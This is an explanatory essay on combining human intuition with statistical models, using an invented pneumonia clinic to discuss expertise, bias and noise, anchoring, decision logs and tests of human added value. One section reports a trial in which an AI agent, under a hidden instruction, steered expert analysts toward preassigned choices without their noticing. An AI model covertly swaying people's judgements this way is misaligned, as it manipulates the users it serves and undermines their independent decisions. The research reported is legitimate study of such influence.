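# When a hybrid decision system should rely on human intuition and when to discount it

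## When expert intuition is reliable and how it fails

A hybrid decision system uses both a model and a person to reach a judgement. The model, a statistical formula or a machine-learning program, turns recorded data about a case into a recommendation, usually a probability. The person judges the same case independently, often with information that isn't in the recorded data. Much of that judgement is intuition, which here means a judgement that comes quickly, without reasoning the person can fully state. A rule called the gate decides whether the person's or the model's judgement counts on a given case. Designers can write the gate by hand, but often a program learns it from past cases. Handing a case to the person is called deferral. Some systems have no gate and instead average the two judgements, or let the person override the model, which means replacing its recommendation.

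Suppose a clinic has 1,000 chest X-rays to read for pneumonia. A model receives only the images and gives each one a probability of pneumonia. A radiologist reads the same images and also gives probabilities, but she can see how hard each patient is breathing and whether he looks feverish, and hear what he says about the past week. Later tests establish who had pneumonia, so the clinic can score both sets of probabilities.

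The clinic is invented, but Collab-CXR is a similar, real data set. It contains the probabilities that 227 professional radiologists gave for 324 past chest X-rays, and *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (2026) uses it in one of its experiments. The experimenters created four conditions by varying whether the radiologist saw an AI's assessment and whether she had the patient's clinical history. In one of the designs, 159 radiologists read 60 cases each, 15 under each condition. A written history conveys less than seeing the patient in person, but it also gives the radiologist information that the image lacks.

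### Recognition learned from experience

The psychologist Herbert Simon held that intuition is recognition. A cue in the situation calls up information stored in memory, and that information supplies the answer. Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein both endorse this definition in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), although they came from rival camps and had expected to disagree more than they did. Klein had spent much of his career studying the successes of experienced decision makers such as firefighters, while Kahneman had spent much of his on experiments in which intuition went wrong.

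Klein's study of fireground commanders found that under time pressure they usually considered only one option, rather than comparing two as he and his colleagues had expected. The commanders imagined carrying out the option and acted on it if it seemed likely to work. If it did not, they modified it, and they turned to another only when they could not make the first one work. Their first option was usually good because they had learned to recognize patterns from a decade or more of real and imagined fires.

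People who recognise a pattern often cannot say what it consists of. Nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit could pick out infants with a dangerous infection before blood tests turned positive, but at first could not say how. Interviewers took them through particular incidents and identified a range of cues. Some were absent from the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs in adults. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) collects similar cases. Expert aircraft spotters in the Second World War did not know how they had acquired their skill, so instructors had to work out the training partly by trial and error. Experts at telling the sex of day-old chicks had learned on live birds, with other experts checking their answers. But in 1987, Biederman and Shiffrar gave novices about a minute's instruction on a single contour, and the novices'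 scores on 18 hard photographs rose from 60.5% to 84%.

A judgement that an expert cannot explain may still rest on a definite cue that somebody could write down and perhaps give to a model, or it may rest on nothing. The lack of an explanation does not show which is true.

### A regular environment and practice with feedback

If intuition is recognition, it can be no better than the cues and learning behind it. Kahneman and Klein therefore set two conditions for trusting it. First, the environment must be regular enough to offer valid cues, meaning stable relationships between what a person can observe and what happens next. Second, the person must have had an adequate chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick, unambiguous feedback. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe a consensus since the 1990s that expertise in decisions is real but emerges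 only under specifiable conditions.

The fireground commander meets both conditions. A building about to collapse very likely gives some sign of it, and the commander soon finds out whether the sign meant anything. The stock picker fails the regularity condition. If public information could predict how a share would do, the price would already reflect it, so there is nothing to learn from experience. Kahneman and Klein put long-range political forecasting in the same class, because the experts in Philip Tetlock's long study did no better than untrained newspaper readers. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026), which still relies on the two conditions, reports that in Tetlock's later work, forecasters who used structured methods and regularly checked their probabilities against events outperformed both unstructured experts and purely statistical approaches. The forecasters' trouble seems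 to have been partly a matter of method and feedback, which is a reason to be slow to dismiss a whole field.

Experts can also learn the wrong lesson from practice. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century physician who often had intuitions about which patients on the ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked these intuitions by feeling the patients' tongues, but he did not wash his hands between patients, so he spread the infection and his predictions usually came true.

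Most professionals meet the two conditions for some of their tasks and not for others. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and think it is the rule. An auditor may judge accounts receivable well and signs of fraud badly. James Shanteau's 1992 review of occupations lists physicians, nurses and auditors both among those with real expertise and among those without it. The clinic therefore cannot decide when to rely on its radiologist's intuition just by asking whether she is good overall. Chest X-rays are a fairly regular environment, but if she rarely learns what her patients turned out to have, twenty years of reading will have given her practice without much feedback. She may be excellent on the common presentations whose outcomes she learns and poor on the rest.

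### Why confidence is a poor guide

Kahneman and Klein argue that an expert's confidence doesn't show whether her intuition is reliable, because an intuition that comes from skill feels the same to her as one that comes from a crude mental shortcut. For example, suppose a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Nearly everyone immediately thinks the ball costs ten cents. It costs five, and about half the students at top American universities give the wrong answer, though a quick check would reveal the mistake.

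People tend to feel confident when their evidence is consistent, even if it is poor. Several weak indications from the same source will agree with one another, and that agreement makes the evidence feel strong. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman interviewed and tested candidates for officer training. He felt that he knew each candidate and could predict how he would do. Statistics from the training school showed that the assessments had negligible validity, but his feeling of knowing the candidates was just as strong afterward. He named this the illusion of validity. Decades later, in Evan Nesterak's interview *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*, he said that the gut makes a coherent story by removing the contradictions, and that other people then trust the storyteller for being so confident.

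Some experts, such as weather forecasters and engineers, do tend to know where their competence ends, which Kahneman and Klein attribute to their professions' standard methods, clear feedback and direct consequences. Confidence is therefore most informative where the two conditions for reliable intuition already hold, and least informative where it would be most useful to a hybrid system. When a radiologist says she is 95% sure, the clinic can check that number against her past record, but the number alone is not a reason to defer to her.

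### Clinical and statistical prediction

The debate over whether to trust experts or formulas predates computers. In 1942 the psychologist Gordon Allport objected to drawing conclusions about individuals from group statistics. Even if 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, he wrote, a particular delinquent does not necessarily have an 80% chance of reoffending, because his future depends on the pattern of his own life. The epidemiologist Bradford Hill replied, in effect, that if every patient were unique, clinicians could not judge a new patient either, since their experience also comes from other patients. Recht (2025) recounts this exchange in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* as background to Paul Meehl's *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), which made the dispute an empirical question.

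Meehl, an American psychologist, asked whether a trained person's informal judgement or a fixed rule based on past frequencies predicts better from the same data. One of his early cases was a 1928 parole study by Ernest Burgess, who scored prisoners 0 or 1 on each of 21 factors and added up the points. One of the 68 men with 16 points or more offended again, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five. The formula matched or beat two prison psychiatrists. It was right for 86% of the men it marked as safe, compared with 85% and 80% for the psychiatrists, and for 51% of the men it marked as likely violators, compared with 30% and 51%. The psychiatrists could also answer "uncertain", an option the formula did not have.

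Meehl found about 20 such comparisons, and in almost all of them the statistical prediction was more accurate. Later meta-analyses also found that clinicians seldom did better. William Grove and colleagues covered 136 studies in 2000, mostly in psychology and medicine. The mechanical method did better in 63, the two were about equal in 65, and the clinicians did better in 8. In 2006, Stefanía Ægisdóttir and colleagues compiled 48 predictions and found that the statistical method did better in 52% and the clinician in 10%.

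Recht argues that this outcome follows almost by definition from the way Meehl set the contest. Group together all the cases whose recorded data are identical, and let q be the share of them in which the event happens. A predictor who gives every case in the group the probability p has an average squared error of

(p − q)² + q(1 − q).

Only the first term depends on the predictor, and it is zero when p equals q, so the best possible answer is the group's own rate, which is a statistic. Anyone with the same data who departs from that rate, or who gives different answers to identical cases, adds error. The proof assumes a short list of possible outcomes, machine-readable data, and scoring by averages. It also assumes that future cases resemble past ones, and Recht stresses that this often fails because populations change. Some medical risk scores lose their value within years but stay in use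 for decades.

The argument covers only a person who has the same data as the formula, which is a gap that matters for hybrid systems. Kahneman and Klein point out that Meehl's formulas used only a subset of the information the clinicians had, yet still predicted better. The clinicians' extra information did not make up for their errors in using it. Much of the problem was inconsistency, and a statistical model of a judge's own habits tends to predict better than the judge. The comparisons were also mostly in settings with weak cues, where a formula benefits from applying each cue every time. Kahneman and Klein expect formulas to outperform people easily in such settings, and also in those so predictable that people err only through lapses of attention. They give people a better chance between these extremes.

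### The broken leg

Meehl himself supplied the standard example of the best objection to his finding. An actuarial table shows that Professor Glotz goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays, but this Friday he has a broken leg. The table doesn't account for broken legs, so its prediction is still 90%, while anyone who met Glotz that morning would correctly put the chance near zero.

One rare fact should therefore overrule the formula. But Meehl did not accept the clinician's word as enough to establish that such a fact is present, and wrote that "always the actuary will have the final word". When a clinician says that a case is different, the decision maker should check how often the clinician has been right after saying so before, and ignore him if the formula has the better record.

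People who can spot real exceptions may still predict less accurately than the table if they overrule it too often. Suppose the table predicts that Glotz will go to the cinema on Friday, as he does nine times in ten, and someone overrules it on ten Fridays. On three of them Glotz has a broken leg, so overruling turns three wrong predictions into right ones. On the other seven he only looked tired, and he goes as often as usual. The table would have been right on 6.3 of those seven Fridays on average, while the person who overrules it is right on 0.7. Overall, the ten overrides lose 2.6 correct predictions. With these figures, overruling improves accuracy only if more than four in nine of the supposed exceptions are genuine.

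### What a person can add

The broken leg is an example of private information, which is anything relevant that the person knows and the model's inputs do not contain. Its value follows from Recht's formula. Suppose 100 of the clinic's X-rays give the model identical data, and 30 of those patients have pneumonia. The model's best prediction is 30% for each patient, with an average squared error of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. The radiologist sees the patients and can divide them into 50 who look ill, of whom 25 have pneumonia, and 50 who look well, of whom 5 do. If she predicts 50% for the first group and 10% for the second, the error falls to 0.17. The model could not match this by handling the image data better, because the data are identical for all 100 patients.

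Experts may have context that an algorithm lacks. In *Situated Action in Pre-Hospital Critical Care Dispatch* (2026), clinicians describe listening for a baby's cry in the background of a call about a choking child, and asking at once whether that is the patient. After a road accident, they ask how far away the cyclist landed or whether the van is dented. These are the clinicians' own accounts and do not measure how much the extra facts improve a decision. A trial at Georgia State University comes closer to a measurement. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) estimates that advisers there plausibly drew on context the algorithm lacked in roughly two-thirds of their interventions with students.

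Whether information is private to the person depends on the model. A program that processed the call's audio would also pick up the baby's cry, and Recht notes that the range of things machines can read keeps growing. A designer who learns what information the person is using can sometimes add it to the model's inputs.

A person may also find a pattern in the shared data that the model missed, either because the person is better at spotting it or because the designers chose a poor formula. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, child-welfare screeners used both a risk score and their own judgement. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* cites a study in which their decisions narrowed the gap in screen-in rates between Black and white children from 20% under the algorithm alone to 9%. A smaller gap does not by itself prove that the decisions were more accurate, and the screeners may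 also have had private information.

### Bias, noise and the error equation

Bias, noise and incidental emotion can offset these gains. Bias is error in one direction, on average, over many judgements. Noise is unwanted variation between judgements of the same or equivalent cases. The radiologist is biased if her probabilities are too high in general, and noisy if she gives the same X-ray 40% on Monday and 65% on Thursday. Incidental emotion, a feeling caused by something unrelated to the case, such as a quarrel over the rota, can increase either one. Alarm at a patient's colour is not incidental, and may be the first sign of something the image does not show. The National Academies' *Advancing the Art and Science of Decision-Making* (2026) recommends asking whether a strong feeling points to something missing from the data or pushes towards overriding sound data.

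Bias and noise combine by a simple rule. Write each error as the average error plus a deviation from that average, then square and take the mean. The deviations average to zero, so the cross term drops out:

mean squared error = bias² + noise²,

where noise is the standard deviation of the errors. Suppose the radiologist's probabilities are 10 points too high on average and her errors scatter around that average with a standard deviation of 15 points. Her mean squared error is 100 + 225 = 325. Removing the whole of the bias would bring it down to 225, and removing the whole of the noise would bring it down to 100, so the noise is costing her more. (Error here means distance from the probability that the evidence supports. If the clinic scores her against the bare outcome, pneumonia or none, the second term also absorbs the uncertainty that no reader could remove.)

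Noise gets less attention than bias because it is visible only when several people judge the same case or one person judges it twice. Nesterak cites an example from *Noise*, the book Kahneman wrote with Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein. Executives at an insurance company expected their underwriters to differ by about 10% on the same case, but they differed by about 55%.

Noise and bias also respond to different remedies. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, calculates that averaging the scores of twelve judges whose noise is independent reduces the noise to 0.29 of one judge's. But if their individual biases correlate at 0.9, as they might among people with the same training, averaging the twelve reduces bias only about as much as averaging 1.1 independent judges would. If the clinic used twelve radiologists who all read 10 points too high, averaging would reduce the error from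 325 to about 119, most of it bias, and the panel's scores would be more consistent but still too high.

Splitting a difference in forecasting scores into bias (systematic error), information (knowledge relevant to the outcome) and noise (random scatter) helps show how much the judge knows, which neither term of the equation measures. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) applies this decomposition to language models trained under different scoring rules. One rule brought the largest gain from information, and another the largest gain from reduced bias. A hybrid system needs to make the same distinction for its human judge. A radiologist with a poor overall score may know little, or she may know a great deal and report it badly, in which case the clinic would lose useful information by ignoring her.

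### Complementarity

The aim of a hybrid system is complementarity, meaning that the person and the model together do better than either alone. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) discusses two sources of complementarity, differences in information and differences in capability, and stresses that one can establish it only from outcomes, after the decision.

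The value of combining a model with human intuition depends largely on whether the two make the same mistakes. Say a model errs on 10 cases in 100 and a person on 15. If the model's ten errors all fall among the person's fifteen, no rule for choosing between them can do better than always using the model. If they share only two errors, a perfect rule would err on just those two cases, even though the person is less accurate overall. More generally, when the errors of model and person are negatively correlated, a decision maker who is unsure how good each one's information is can find strategies guaranteed to improve expected utility (Byun and Wilder, 2026, *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*). Byun and Wilder also observe that people routinely fail to realise such gains, even when the model gives them a useful signal.

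In radiology, it is hard to tell useful overrides from harmful ones. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists over more than 100,000 scans while a hospital system introduced an AI that detects blood clots in the lung. The radiologists agreed with 84% of the AI's positive findings and 97% of its negative ones. Some rejected half of the clots it flagged and others almost none, though differences between their patients may explain part of this variation. As a group, they rejected 30% of its positive findings at first and 12% by the second year, which could reflect either well-founded trust or declining vigilance. When radiologists diagnosed a clot and the AI did not, the radiologist and the AI agreed that there was no clot in 54% of follow-up scans within 30 days. Some of the original diagnoses may have been wrong, but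 treatment may also have dissolved some of the clots.

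## Collecting human judgements that the model has not influenced

Radiologists in the blood-clot study came to reject fewer of the AI's findings, but the study could not show whether this was because they had good reason to trust it or because they had become less vigilant. Recording each radiologist's judgement before they saw the AI's answer would have helped to distinguish between the two explanations.

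A judgement made after seeing the model's answer mixes the person's own view with the pull of that answer. Suppose the clinic's model gives a patient a 30% chance of pneumonia and the radiologist, having seen that number, writes down 40%. She may have believed 50% and moved halfway towards the model. She may have believed 90% and moved most of the way, or believed 40% and ignored the model altogether. If h is her own view, m is the model's probability and w is the weight she gives the model, her final answer is

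f = wm + (1 − w)h.

The clinic knows f and m, which leaves one equation with two unknowns.

For the 100 patients whose X-rays look identical to the model, the radiologist's own answers, 50% for those who look ill and 10% for those who look well, had an average squared error of 0.17, against 0.21 for the model's 30%. If she sees the 30% first and moves halfway towards it, she says 40% and 20%, and her error rises to 0.18. If she moves all the way, her error equals the model's. Her record then looks the same as that of someone who knew nothing beyond the image, so a gate trained on it would not learn to defer to her.

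### Anchoring and automation bias

Anchoring, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in 1974, is the tendency to stay close to the first number or suggestion one meets. It can happen without a machine, as when the first figure named in a meeting pulls later estimates toward it. Automation bias is the tendency to let a machine's answer replace one's own examination of the case. The two look alike in a log of final answers, which doesn't show how closely someone examined the case. An anchored radiologist may study the X-ray closely and still end up too near the model's number, while one with automation bias studies it less.

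Seeing a model's prediction can make clinicians' judgements worse when the model is wrong. The physician Azra Bihorac, in *When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis* (2026), describes a study by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues in which 457 American clinicians assessed cases of acute respiratory failure. Systematically biased AI predictions lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points compared with working unaided, and showing them which parts of the chest X-ray the model had used recovered little of the loss. In a trial in Lahore, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues planted errors in half of the AI suggestions available to one group of physicians. That group averaged 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for physicians whose suggestions were all accurate. All 44 physicians in the trial had just taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate an AI's answers.

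### When the model's answer comes first

A trial from the AI company Anthropic, published in October 2026, shows how far a model can influence a person's judgement when there is no right answer to correct it. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin recruited 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates what causes what. Each spent about an hour analysing data with Claude Code, an AI agent that writes and runs code, to estimate how an advisory programme had affected the farms in a fictional cooperative and recommend whether to extend or end it.

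In *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026), the analysts had to make four choices, each between two defensible options. They could measure crop yield per hectare or per unit of operating cost, compare farms by their adjusted levels or by their changes over time, count all the cooperative's members or only the enrolled farms, and weight farms equally or by production. For each analyst and each choice, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. The agent had a hidden instruction to make an honest case for that option and to give way if the data clearly contradicted it.

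The analysts took the agent's option 86% of the time. A coin flip chose that option, so someone who ignored the agent would have matched it half the time. This means the coin in effect settled about 72% of the choices, and the analysts agreed with it by chance on half of the rest. A fifth coin flip, for the final recommendation, had a smaller effect of 17 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. But in an exploratory analysis, the four earlier flips alone correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one.

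Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) contrasts this result with the usual assumption that experts who hand work to an agent still make the decisions that matter. The analysts seem to have shared that assumption. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they justified their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent at all. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German account of the paper, none of them suspected that the agent's position had been fixed in advance, and those who followed it every time were as sure of their recommendation as everyone else. So if a model has influenced a radiologist's recorded judgements, a clinic can't correct the record by asking her afterwards how much the model swayed her.

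The agent stated its position before the analyst did in 77% of the decisions, and many analysts probably had no view yet. Analysts who had already taken a side still switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed.

The trial's 86% is a poor guide to other settings. The trial used one task with synthetic data, and the agent was told to take a side. That instruction may matter less than it seems to, because an agent without it still picked the same five options in 91% of runs. The analysts knew the methods but not the subject, so they had little private information to weigh against the agent's arguments. A radiologist who has just watched a patient struggle for breath has more. The researchers also registered their analysis plan after the first 17 participants had begun. Finally, both options were defensible, so following the agent was not an error, and the trial measures influence, not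 accuracy.

### Protecting the record and improving the decision

The obvious remedy is to make the person answer first, which researchers call cognitive forcing. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues tested it in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (2026) with 30 physicians and 18 final-year medical students. Each participant classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with help from an AI they were told was 96% accurate. Half saw the AI's answer before they listened. The other half listened, recorded a classification and a confidence rating, and only then saw the AI's answer and could revise.

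The researchers had edited the AI's answers to become less accurate over time. It was right on 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the ten after that and none of the last ten. The accuracy of the physicians' final answers also fell, from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Answering before seeing the AI's answer did not help overall, and in the last block the physicians who did so were less accurate than the others, at 52% against 65%. Only six of the 48 physicians reported afterwards that they had noticed the decline. Even when asked directly whether the AI had changed, only 18 said it had become less reliable.

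Yet the physicians' first answers, given before they saw the AI's, did not get significantly worse across the four blocks. The physicians could hear the murmurs about as well at the end as at the start, but they gave up some of their correct classifications after seeing the AI's answers. Their confidence in their first answers fell throughout, faster than their trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% led the physicians to doubt themselves when they and the AI disagreed.

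Asking physicians for their answers before showing them the AI's can improve the final decision and preserve a record of what they thought independently. In this trial, it did only the second. If a hospital had stored only the final answers, the physicians' skill would have appeared to collapse along with the AI's. Storing the first answers as well would have shown that they were better than the AI's once the AI began to fail, which is the pattern a gate must be trained to recognise.

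The trial was small, and its AI failed faster and more completely than a real one is likely to. The order of the blocks was fixed, and in the last block the researchers also paired each sound with the picture of a different recording, so confusion may partly explain the result there. The physicians never met a patient, and they might have held to their first answers more firmly if they had been given more than a recording and a line about age and sex.

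Other evidence on the final decision is mixed. Schlicker and colleagues had expected forcing to help partly because a 2021 study by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos found that it can reduce overreliance on AI. In a trial by Everett and colleagues, reported by Bihorac, 70 American physicians worked through written cases. Their reasoning scores averaged 82% when they gave the first opinion and 85% when the AI did, a difference that was not statistically significant. In a review in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, W. Michael Brode still recommends forming an assessment before consulting AI. That seems right because it records a judgement the AI has not influenced, but a clinic should not count on it to improve the final readings.

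The Everett trial also shows that a physician's judgement can influence the model's. When the AI was given a physician's list of three diagnoses before answering, its answer included all three in 48% of the exchanges examined, compared with only 3% when it answered first. A physician who tells a chatbot what she suspects therefore learns little if it agrees. The clinic's model receives only the image, so it can't copy the radiologist, but a system built on a language model should store the model's answer before giving it the person's. Independence also matters to any system that averages the two answers.

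### What else the person has seen

Hiding the model's answer on the present case does not remove the effect of its earlier answers. In the heart-sound trial, physicians rated their confidence before seeing the AI's answer, yet their confidence fell after many rounds of disagreeing with it. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) models decision makers' response to algorithmic advice as depending on how many advised cases they have already handled. In that model, the response weakens as they see more errors in the predictions. It also weakens as more cases are marked "high risk", because they have limited capacity to act on such warnings. The clinic should therefore keep its cases in chronological order and, if it can, collect a batch of readings before the radiologist first uses its model.

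Seeing a colleague's opinion also biases the judgements people record. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise already marked 5 out of 10. The teachers had a list of which of the five answers were correct, so they could easily work out the fair mark. It was 8 in one version and 2 in the other, so the 5 was either too harsh or too lenient. Some teachers read that a colleague had given the 5, and others that an algorithm had.

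In the harsh version, teachers who believed the mark came from a colleague ended up 1.39 points from the fair mark on average, and those who believed it came from an algorithm ended up 1.59 points away. Goulas and colleagues' regression estimate of the difference is 0.30 points, or 22%, which is larger than the raw gap of 0.20 points. In the lenient version, the label made no statistically significant difference. The researchers attribute over half of the effect in the harsh version to teachers' views of how able and responsible the algorithm was. That explanation is less secure than the effect, because on average teachers rated the algorithm below the colleague in both versions.

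Whether the wrong mark was attributed to AI or to a colleague made less difference than one might expect. Even under a colleague's name, it threw teachers off by almost 1.4 points, although they had the correct answers in front of them. The radiologist should therefore record her first judgement before she sees any other reading, human or machine.

Small changes to what a system displays can also affect people's judgements, so answers given under one display may not predict what the same person would say under another. *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* treats the person's answer as a random quantity whose distribution depends on the signal she receives, and the choice of signal as part of the system's design. It cites work by Vodrahalli and colleagues in which changing the displayed confidence score changed people's judgements, and an experiment by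 Bondi and colleagues in which people did better when the system told them it had deferred a case to them but hid its prediction. Telling someone that a case has been deferred is also a signal, since it suggests that the case is hard for the model.

### What to ask for

The simplest judgement to collect is a verdict of pneumonia or no pneumonia. It is quick to give and matches what clinicians already write down, but it can omit the information the clinic wants. If "yes" means that pneumonia is more likely than not, the radiologist answers "no" both for the patients she puts at 50% and for those she puts at 10%. All 100 patients with identical images then get the same verdict, and the record no longer shows her ability to tell the ill from the well. A lower threshold would preserve that information in this case but might lose it in another.

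A probability keeps the distinction, and the clinic can reward an honest one. *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (2022) describes an experiment in which participants predicted the outcomes of pretrial release for 50 defendants. Their pay for each prediction depended on

score = 1 − (prediction − outcome)²,

where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The penalty is the squared error again, so a participant can expect to earn the most by reporting the probability she believes.

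In one condition of that experiment, participants made a prediction, then saw the algorithm's, and could revise or keep their own. In another, a program estimated whether the algorithm would be more accurate than the prediction the participant had just made, and showed the algorithm's prediction only if so. Selecting advice this way requires the participant's first prediction to be recorded beforehand.

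A confidence rating is easier to give than a probability but harder to use. The heart-sound physicians chose from five levels, from "I am guessing" to "absolutely confident", and the outcome of a single case can't show whether "fairly confident" was right or wrong. The clinic has to learn from the radiologist's past readings how often she is right at each level, and the heart-sound results suggest that her ratings may drift even when her accuracy doesn't change. Still, a rating given alongside a probability adds information. She may say 30% because the signs are mixed or because she barely saw the patient, and another minute at the bedside would probably change her answer only in the second case.

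A weakness of numerical scales is that people often leave the slider where it was. *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reanalysed 7,200 trials in which 240 people saw whether an AI had been right and then rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be right in future. The rating did not change in 67% of the trials. When it did, the size of the change was close to what a standard statistical benchmark implied. An unchanged rating may mean that the person learned nothing, or that she rounded, lost interest or changed her mind by too little to bother moving the slider. These were beliefs about an AI and not about patients, but the same caution applies to a radiologist who repeats her 50% after seeing the model's 30%, because the model may still have affected her.

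The last option is to ask only for what the person knows and the model does not. Ibrahim, Kim and Tong proposed this in *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* (2021). They asked people how far the algorithm's forecast should move to account for information it had not used, instead of asking for a forecast. An adjustment can contain less noise than a full forecast. Suppose the radiologist's noise, which has a standard deviation of 15 points, comes from two independent sources, with 12 points from reading the image and 9 from judging the patient's appearance. The variances add up to 144 + 81 = 225. The model already reads the image consistently, so if she supplies only an adjustment for the patient's appearance, the variance she contributes drops from 225 to 81. Ibrahim, Kim and Tong's experiments with students and online workers supported the prediction that adjustments work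 better than forecasts when people are inconsistent in how they use the data they share with the model.

For the clinic's 100 patients, the ideal adjustments are 20 points up for those who look ill and 20 points down for those who look well. The radiologist can give these adjustments without seeing the model's 30% if she knows the model has only the image. But she may not be able to separate how the patient looks from what the X-ray shows. If a shadow on the X-ray has already made her think the patient looks ill, her adjustment counts the shadow a second time. An adjustment also goes out of date when the designers give the model new inputs, whereas a probability is still a record of what she thought.

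The clinic would do best to ask first for a probability, then for a short note of anything relevant that the image does not show and, if possible, how much it should change the probability. The clinic can then score the original probability separately, and a note such as "breathing hard" may reveal something the designers could add to the model.

### The decision log

The clinic needs one entry for each of its 1,000 X-rays. The example below is for one of the patients to whom the model gives 30%.

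| Field | What to record | Example |
|---|---|---|
| First judgement | Probability before any other reading is visible, with a note of private information | 50%; breathing hard, looks feverish; +20 points |
| Confidence | Rating on a fixed scale, given with the first judgement | 4 out of 5 |
| Time | Date, clock time, place in the day's sequence, and seconds spent on each answer | 14:10, 31st case of the day, 75 seconds, then 20 |
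| Model output shown | Exactly what appeared on the screen and when, with the model's version | 30%, after the first judgement; no highlighted regions |
| Final decision | Probability after the model's answer, and the action taken | 40%; treated |
| Outcome | Result of later tests, with their date | Pneumonia confirmed |

The software should lock the first judgement before it displays anything else, because a radiologist who can go back will sometimes change her first answer to match her last. If she saw no model output, the log should say so explicitly, since a blank could also mean that the software failed to record what she saw. The log should include the model's probability even when she never saw it, so that the clinic can compare it with her judgement.

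The outcome has to come from later tests, because using the final decision would mean checking the radiologist's judgement against her own answer. If nobody tested the patient, the outcome field stays empty. These gaps will not be random if doctors mainly order tests for patients they already suspect have the disease.

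## Testing whether a person knows something the model does not

Once the clinic has enough log entries with outcomes, it can check whether the radiologist's first judgements contain information the model lacks. A radiologist who is less accurate than the model overall may still improve on it in some cases, so comparing their overall accuracy is not enough.

Suppose the model gives a 30% risk to another 200 of the clinic's patients, and 60 of them turn out to have pneumonia. The radiologist flags 60 of the 200 as ill, and 45 of those have pneumonia, as do 15 of the 140 she does not flag. If the model's risks were converted to yes-or-no answers, all 200 would be classified as not having pneumonia, and 60 of those answers would be wrong. The radiologist is wrong about 30. If she also made 50 more mistakes than the model on the other 800 X-rays, she would be less accurate overall. A clinic that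 looked only at average accuracy would then ignore her judgements, even though they halve the errors in this group.

*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) distinguishes the value of a source of information on its own from its marginal value, which is what it adds to the information the decision maker already has. In its example, an AI becomes more accurate by getting better at things the human expert already knew, so it helps the expert very little. Likewise, a person who is excellent at reading X-rays may add nothing to a model that reads them equally well.

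### Patients with identical records

The simplest way to test whether a person adds information is to see whether they can tell apart patients whose recorded data are identical, since no model can do so from those data alone.

*Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2024) applies this test to physicians' decisions about whether to admit 2,893 emergency room patients with gastrointestinal bleeding. A standard formula, the Glasgow-Blatchford Score, rates these patients' risk from nine inputs. The researchers grouped patients who matched on all nine, then checked whether those the physicians admitted were more likely to suffer an adverse event than those they sent home.

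On average they were, which suggests that the physicians used information outside the nine inputs. But the matching produced 669 groups, most with only a handful of patients, so it could not show which patients benefit from a physician's opinion. Testing 669 groups at the usual 5% level could produce about 33 positive results by chance, and few groups are large enough to pass a stricter test. The problem is worse with X-rays, because no two images are identical, so each group would contain only one patient.

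The researchers also grouped patients by their overall score, which gave much larger groups. The physicians' decisions still helped predict adverse events at most values of the score. This shows that physicians know something the score does not convey, but a better formula might extract the same information from the same nine inputs.

### Groups that no available model can divide

Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, developed a test that falls between these extremes. The designer first chooses a class of models, F, that the clinic could realistically use, such as all decision trees up to a certain size. Let X be the data a model receives, Y the outcome (1 if the patient is ill, 0 if not) and Ŷ the person's judgement, a number from 0 to 1. A set of cases S is an indistinguishable group, with tolerance α, if every model f in the class satisfies

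|Cov(f(X), Y | X in S)| ≤ α.

Covariance is the average of the product of two quantities minus the product of their averages. It is positive when the two tend to be high together and zero when they have no linear relationship. The definition therefore requires that, within the group, no model's predictions be more than slightly related to who is ill.

A multicalibrated partition divides all the cases into groups of this kind. A patient's group may be very informative, since one group might have a 5% risk and another 60%. But once the clinic knows the group, the models in the class add almost no further information about the patient's risk.

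If the class contains only one model, each such group consists of cases that get the same answer. If it contains several, the clinic can group cases so that each model's answers barely vary within a group. If no model's predictions vary by more than 4α within a group, their standard deviation there is at most 2α. The standard deviation of a yes-or-no outcome is at most ½, and a covariance can't exceed the product of the two standard deviations, so the covariance between each model's predictions and the outcome is at most α. For example, if every model's predictions stay within a range of four percentage points, α is 0.01.

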